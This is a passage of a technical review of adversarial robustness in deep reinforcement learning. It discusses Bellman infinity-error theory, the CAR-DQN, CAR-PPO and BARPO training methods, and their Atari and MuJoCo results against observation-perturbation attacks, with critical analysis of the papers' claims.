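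Li and colleagues conclude from this that the exploitable set has size 2ε + O(h(δ)), where h(δ) is the size of the set on which φ gives two actions similar probabilities. They state this for any MDP, but the 2ε term is right only when the state space is one-dimensional and the optimal action changes once. If the optimal action changes at three well-separated points on a line, even a perfect policy has an exploitable set of total length 6ε.

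The theorem also assumes that φ's most probable action is optimal at every state. During training, φ is only an improvement on the current policy, so this assumption may not hold until late in training, if ever.

### In what sense the infinity-error is necessary

Li and colleagues prove that a small average error can't guarantee robustness in every MDP, which is weaker than their claim that the infinity-error is "necessary" for robustness. They prove each negative result by constructing a particular MDP and a particular function or policy with badly placed errors. They don't prove that training on average error produces such functions, or that every method based on averages fails.

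In a finite problem, a small average error limits the largest error, because error can't concentrate in ever narrower spikes. A grid with 25 cells and four actions has 100 action-values, so if their average error is 0.001, the largest error is at most 0.1. As the average goes to zero, so does the maximum, although the guarantee gets weaker as the number of states grows.

Smoothness also limits spikes in a continuous space, but much less so in high dimensions. If the error can change by at most 100 per unit of distance, a spike of height 1 must be at least 0.02 wide at its base. Ten such spikes would still let an adversary exploit the parcel machine at every weight, but they would raise the average error from 0.001 to 0.1, which is easier to notice. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, an adversary that can shift each coordinate by 0.05 would need ten billion spikes to cover every state. With the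 same limit on steepness, the average error could still be below 0.00000001. A fairly smooth network with high-dimensional inputs can therefore be fragile almost everywhere and have a tiny average error.

A different average can rule this out. For each true state s, take the largest error in Q at any observation in B(s), then average these local maxima over all states. Suppose the consistency assumption holds, the best action always leads by at least g, and this average is δ. An adversary can exploit a state only if its local maximum is at least g/2, so the exploitable share of states is at most 2δ/g. For the parcel machine, δ = 0.001 would limit that share to 0.4%. The estimate with ten spikes has a local maximum of 1 at every state, so its average is also 1, which is too large to rule out an attack.

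Experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest that searching for harmful observations matters more than taking the maximum over states. The table gives average scores against a PGD attack that changes pixels by up to 1/255.

| Training loss | Pong | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| Average Bellman error | −21.0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst errors near each state | 20.7 | 36,760 |
| The same, with more weight on larger errors | 21.0 | 48,230 |
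| Only the largest error in each batch | 21.0 | 24,540 |

Adding the search to an ordinary average error provided most of the protection. Giving large errors extra weight helped further in RoadRunner. The loss closest to the infinity-error uses only the largest error in each batch, and it did worse in RoadRunner than the average. Li and colleagues attribute this to wasted data, since each update ignores all the other samples.

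They also trained agents on the L^2 Bellman error without the search, and write that the L^1 and L^2 agents scored close to the minimum in every game under attack. In Freeway, however, the attack lowered the L^2 agent's score only from 21.8 to 21.7, though this agent played worse than the others without an attack.

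## Training for the optimal robust policy and what agents achieve

An agent can't compute the Bellman infinity-error during training, because it would have to check every state and action, including false observations from which the environment never continues. In 2024, Li and colleagues replaced this error with a loss that an agent can estimate from samples, in a method they called CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network).

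### From the infinity-error to a training loss

Write TQ for the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, and d(s, a) for the density of the agent's visits. Li and colleagues start from

max over s and a of d(s, a) · max over ŝ in B(s) of | (TQ)(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a) |.

They treat this as equal to the visit-weighted infinity-error, but it can be larger. An error at ŝ now counts if the agent often visits s, even if it never visits ŝ, as with attacked images in video games.

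The agent can't measure (TQ)(ŝ, a), since the game continues from the true state. Li and colleagues therefore substitute (TQ)(s, a), which trains the estimate at a false observation toward the value of the true state. This substitution is harmless for altered images if we give each image the action-values of the frame it came from, but it can cause large errors when false observations are also real states. If the robot on the ledge observes cell 99, it may be on cell 99, where moving forward is worth about 990, or on cell 100, where it is worth 1, so any single estimate is off by at least 494 for one of the two cells.

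Li and colleagues bound the error from this substitution. Let D be the largest visit-weighted change in TQ between a state and its allowed observations. The intended loss is at most the substitute loss plus D, and at least the absolute difference between the substitute loss and D. In smooth environments, D is at most a constant times ε. If D is 0.3, reducing the substitute loss from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the lower bound on the intended loss from 0 to 0.2. Li and colleagues see this as a possible cause of unstable training.

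The maximum over all states remains. CAR-DQN approximates it with a weighted sum over a small batch of recorded steps. For step i, the error is

eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ · max Q̄(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) |,

where Q̄ is an older copy of the network that changes only occasionally. The loss is Σ wᵢeᵢ, with weights wᵢ that are proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ) and add up to 1. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and as λ grows, the loss approaches a plain average. With λ = 1, errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 get weights of 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73.

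Each eᵢ still contains a maximum over false observations, which Li and colleagues approximate in two ways. One uses PGD, which may miss the worst observation and underestimate the error. The other uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. This range covers every allowed attack but is usually too wide, so IBP usually overestimates the error.

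### Results on Atari games

Li and colleagues tested CAR-DQN on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. All agents started from the same DQN, which had already trained for 6 million steps. They then trained for another 4.5 million steps, with ε rising from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million.

The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, first without an attack and then under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1/255. SA-DQN, the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, penalizes changes in the agent's choice of action within B(s).

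| Game | DQN | SA-DQN, PGD | CAR-DQN, PGD | CAR-DQN, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

With the PGD search, CAR-DQN scored more than twice as much as SA-DQN under attack in RoadRunner. The lead was much smaller when both methods used guaranteed bounds. CAR-DQN then scored 48,230 under attack and SA-DQN scored 44,960, with a standard error of about 2,000 on the difference. In BankHeist, CAR-DQN was hardly better than RADIAL, which scored 1,342 with and without the attack. CAR-DQN took about 14 hours to train, compared with 12 for RADIAL, 20 for WocaR and 27 for SA-DQN.

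The comparison of norms showed the same pattern in BankHeist as in RoadRunner. Agents trained on the L^1 and L^2 Bellman errors scored 1,326 and 1,315 without an attack but only 27 and 19 under attack. Agents trained with the search for false observations scored 1,289 under attack when only the largest error counted and 1,316 with a plain average. In Freeway, the corresponding scores were 31.5 and 30.9. In RoadRunner, results were similar for λ between 0.5 and 10.

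### What matching scores can show

Li and colleagues also plotted the scores of CAR-DQN agents throughout training, with and without the PGD attack, over five random seeds. The two curves nearly coincide in all four games. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the optimal robust policy is the Bellman-optimal one and that the consistency assumption is reasonable.

The curves show that this attack had little effect. But apart from sampling error, the score under one attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case value. The PGD attack also perturbs each frame separately to make the agent's preferred action less likely. An attacker that plans ahead might allow a harmless move now to set up a serious mistake later.

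Matching curves also don't show that a policy is optimal, because an agent that ignores its observations gets the same score with and without an attack, however badly it plays. They also don't test the consistency assumption, which is about Q* rather than the trained network. The cautious robot on the ledge has a score that barely drops under attack, even though its environment violates the assumption.

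Li and colleagues also report an action certification rate, the share of frames on which guaranteed bounds prove that no allowed perturbation can change the chosen action. For CAR-DQN with IBP, the rate was between 95% and 99% in the four games. If the rate were 100% in every episode, no allowed attack could change the agent's actions, so its worst-case score would equal its clean score. In Freeway, SA-DQN reached a rate of 100.0% with a score of 30.0, while CAR-DQN scored 33.2 under attack with a rate of 98.1%. CAR-DQN's weaker guarantee matters because, as the ledge example shows, one uncertified decision can be enough to lose most of the reward.

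When trained with the PGD search, CAR-DQN had a certification rate of 0 in all four games. The bounds used for certification may be too loose for networks trained without them, so this result doesn't show that the agents were fragile.

### Standard and adversarial training of robots

In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the approach to simulated robots with CAR-PPO. Ordinary PPO multiplies each sampled action's advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, clipping the ratio so that a single update can't change the policy much. It then updates the policy to increase the average of these products. CAR-PPO instead follows an approximate gradient of the infinity measurement error, the largest weighted divergence between the current policy and an improved one. Li and colleagues report that CAR-PPO outperformed earlier methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

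Later the same year, several of the same researchers reported a serious obstacle in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, which compares two ways of training with PPO. Standard policy optimization (SPO) maximizes the clean value, while adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO) maximizes the value under an adversary. If the adversary stays within intrinsic state neighborhoods, the two objectives have the same optimum.

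The researchers trained 17 agents with each method and reported the one with median performance. They attacked it with random noise, three attacks that search for harmful observations at each step, and two adversaries trained by reinforcement learning (SA-RL and PA-AD). The table gives the clean return and the lowest average return under any of these six attacks. The last column shows BARPO, a method described below.

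| Robot | ε | SPO | ARPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO agents lost much less return under attack, but their returns without attacks were also lower. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the attacks reduced the ARPO agent's return by only 4%, but that return was already 68% below the SPO agent's. On Hopper, an attack that picks observations using learned action-values raised the ARPO agent's average return from 2,101 to 3,156, which shows how far the agent was from the best policy without attacks.

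The results depend heavily on the choice of attack. On Ant, the SPO agent achieved a return of 4,696 under the attack that uses action-values and 1,768 under the one that most changes the agent's actions. Only the learned adversaries reduced its return below zero.

### Why training stops early

The paper attributes the trade-off to gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps and stop where no small step helps. The result is called a first-order stationary policy, and it may be the best policy overall or only better than nearby ones. The paper proves that ARPO approaches a stationary policy. Over K updates, the average squared gradient is at most a term proportional to 1/√K plus a term that depends on how accurately training finds the strongest adversary. The proof assumes smoothness and convexity conditions, which the researchers acknowledge may not strictly hold for deep networks.

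An adversary can add bad stationary policies that don't exist when the agent observes the true state. The paper demonstrates this with a two-state, two-action problem, whose states and actions are renamed here. An agent is either low or high on a hill, and it can push or rest. When the agent is low, pushing gives a reward of −0.45 and moves it high with probability 0.3, while resting gives −0.1 and moves it high with probability 0.01. When the agent is high, both actions give 0.5, and it stays high with probability 0.8 if it pushes and 0.01 if it rests. The adversary can show either state at any time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

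Pushing is the better action in both states, so the consistency assumption holds and always pushing is an optimal robust policy. The table gives values averaged over the two starting states when the agent observes the true state.

| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always push | 1.03 |
| Push only when high | 0.22 |
| Always rest | −0.65 |
| Push only when low | −2.09 |

With true observations, an agent that always rests can improve gradually. It learns to push when high, which keeps it there longer, and pushing when low then becomes worthwhile too. Under attack, the agent cannot improve this way, because if it pushes more on one observation than on the other, the adversary can make it push more when it is low than when it is high, which is the worst combination.

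If the agent raises the probability of pushing equally for both observations, its value first falls from −0.65 to −0.94, when the probability reaches 0.35, and recovers to −0.65 only at about 0.63. Raising the two probabilities unequally doesn't avoid this drop. An agent that changes gradually from always resting to always pushing must at some point push with probability 0.35 when it observes "low", and the adversary can then show it "low" at every step. Always resting is therefore a stationary policy under attack, although it is far from the best one. In the paper's experiment, about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stationary policy.

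This example shows that training can be hard even when clean and worst-case performance share an optimum, but the trade-off on the robots may have a different cause. The robot experiments allowed every observation within ε, so clean and worst-case performance may really conflict there. The ARPO implementation also only approximates the strongest adversary. It collects data without an attack, then searches for the observation that makes the PPO objective worst for each recorded action, without following the consequences over later steps.

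### Training against a different adversary

BARPO, short for bilevel ARPO, replaces the adversary that minimizes value with one that changes the agent's behavior as much as possible. For each visited state s, it looks for the ŝ in B(s) with the largest KL divergence between the action distributions π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ). The agent then learns to earn as much reward as it can when it sees those observations. An update has four steps:

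1. Run the current policy on true observations and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. For each visited state, take ten noisy gradient steps toward the observation that most changes the action distribution.
3. Compute the PPO loss as if the agent had seen that observation.
4. Multiply this loss by a weight κ, add the ordinary PPO loss for the true observation, and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

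SA-PPO, the version of SA-DQN for robots, uses the same kind of false observation but penalizes any change in the agent's behavior. BARPO allows the agent to act differently as long as the new action is also good.

In the hill example, this adversary removes the trap. Whenever the agent responds differently to the two observations, the adversary shows it the wrong one. This only swaps the names of the states, so the agent can again improve gradually. It first learns to push when it observes "low", which it sees when it is high, and then learns to push when it observes "high" too. The final policy always pushes, so it is safe from every adversary. After the first step, however, the agent pushes only when it observes "low", which is the worst policy if observations are true.

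The paper's theoretical argument for this adversary is weaker. The paper proves that if an attacker lowers the agent's value by small gradient steps, the loss is at least roughly proportional to the resulting KL divergence. This doesn't imply that the observation with the largest divergence is harmful, because switching between two equally good actions changes the distribution completely without lowering the agent's value.

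On the robots, BARPO outperformed ARPO in both clean and attacked returns. ARPO had therefore missed better policies, and a conflict between the two goals can't fully explain its low returns. BARPO's clean return was higher than SPO's on Hopper and Walker2d and slightly lower on the other two. Its lowest attacked return exceeded those of SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on all four robots. It beat the best of the three by 4% on Hopper and by 154% on Walker2d. The comparison doesn't include CAR-PPO.

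Part of BARPO's clean performance comes from the ordinary PPO loss. Removing that loss lowered the clean return on Ant from 5,024 to 3,647 and the lowest attacked return from 2,825 to 2,659. Adding it to ARPO also raised ARPO's clean returns, but BARPO's lowest attacked return was still 193% higher than ARPO's on HalfCheetah and 138% higher on Ant.

Humanoid, a robot with 348 observed quantities, was harder for ARPO, which reached a clean return of only 551, compared with 5,227 for SPO and 6,615 for BARPO. BARPO's lowest return under attack was 6,031, just above SA-PPO's 5,889. These tests used four attacks but left out the two learned adversaries, which had done the most damage to SPO on the smaller robots.

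BARPO reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Changing κ on Ant shows this clearly:

| κ | Clean return | Lowest attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,596 | 439 |
| 0.3 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Even with κ = 1.0, attacks reduced the return by 44%. Either the trained agent is still far from a Bellman-optimal policy, or the attacks exploit states where the optimal action really changes. It is impossible to tell which from the experiments without Q*.

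### Tests with thousands of attackers

Because learned adversaries are sensitive to their training settings, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against each agent they tested. Evaluating one agent this way took about 1,382 processor-hours. They tested SA-PPO, RADIAL, WocaR and their own methods on three robots, but did not test CAR-DQN, CAR-PPO or BARPO.

Their results are still relevant to BARPO's lead because both studies used the same ε and trained for 2 million steps. Both also include WocaR with a penalty on changes in the agent's action distribution. The table shows the lowest returns under attack.

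| Robot | WocaR, Andam and colleagues | WocaR, BARPO paper | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,151 | 1,171 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,444 | 1,064 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,397 | 2,270 | 3,181 |

On two robots, WocaR did far better against thousands of attackers than it had in the comparison with BARPO, probably because the researchers chose their agents differently. Andam and colleagues searched over training settings and reported the agent that did best under attack, whereas the BARPO paper used the median of 17 runs. The figures show that differences in tuning and selection can be larger than BARPO's reported lead, but not that WocaR is better than BARPO.

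Andam and colleagues' methods adjust the weight of the robustness term during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen limit. The lowest returns under attack for the best of these methods were 1,487 on Hopper, 4,644 on Walker2d and 4,802 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper without an attack, its return was 2,617, compared with 3,555 for SA-PPO, whose lowest return under attack was 1,129.
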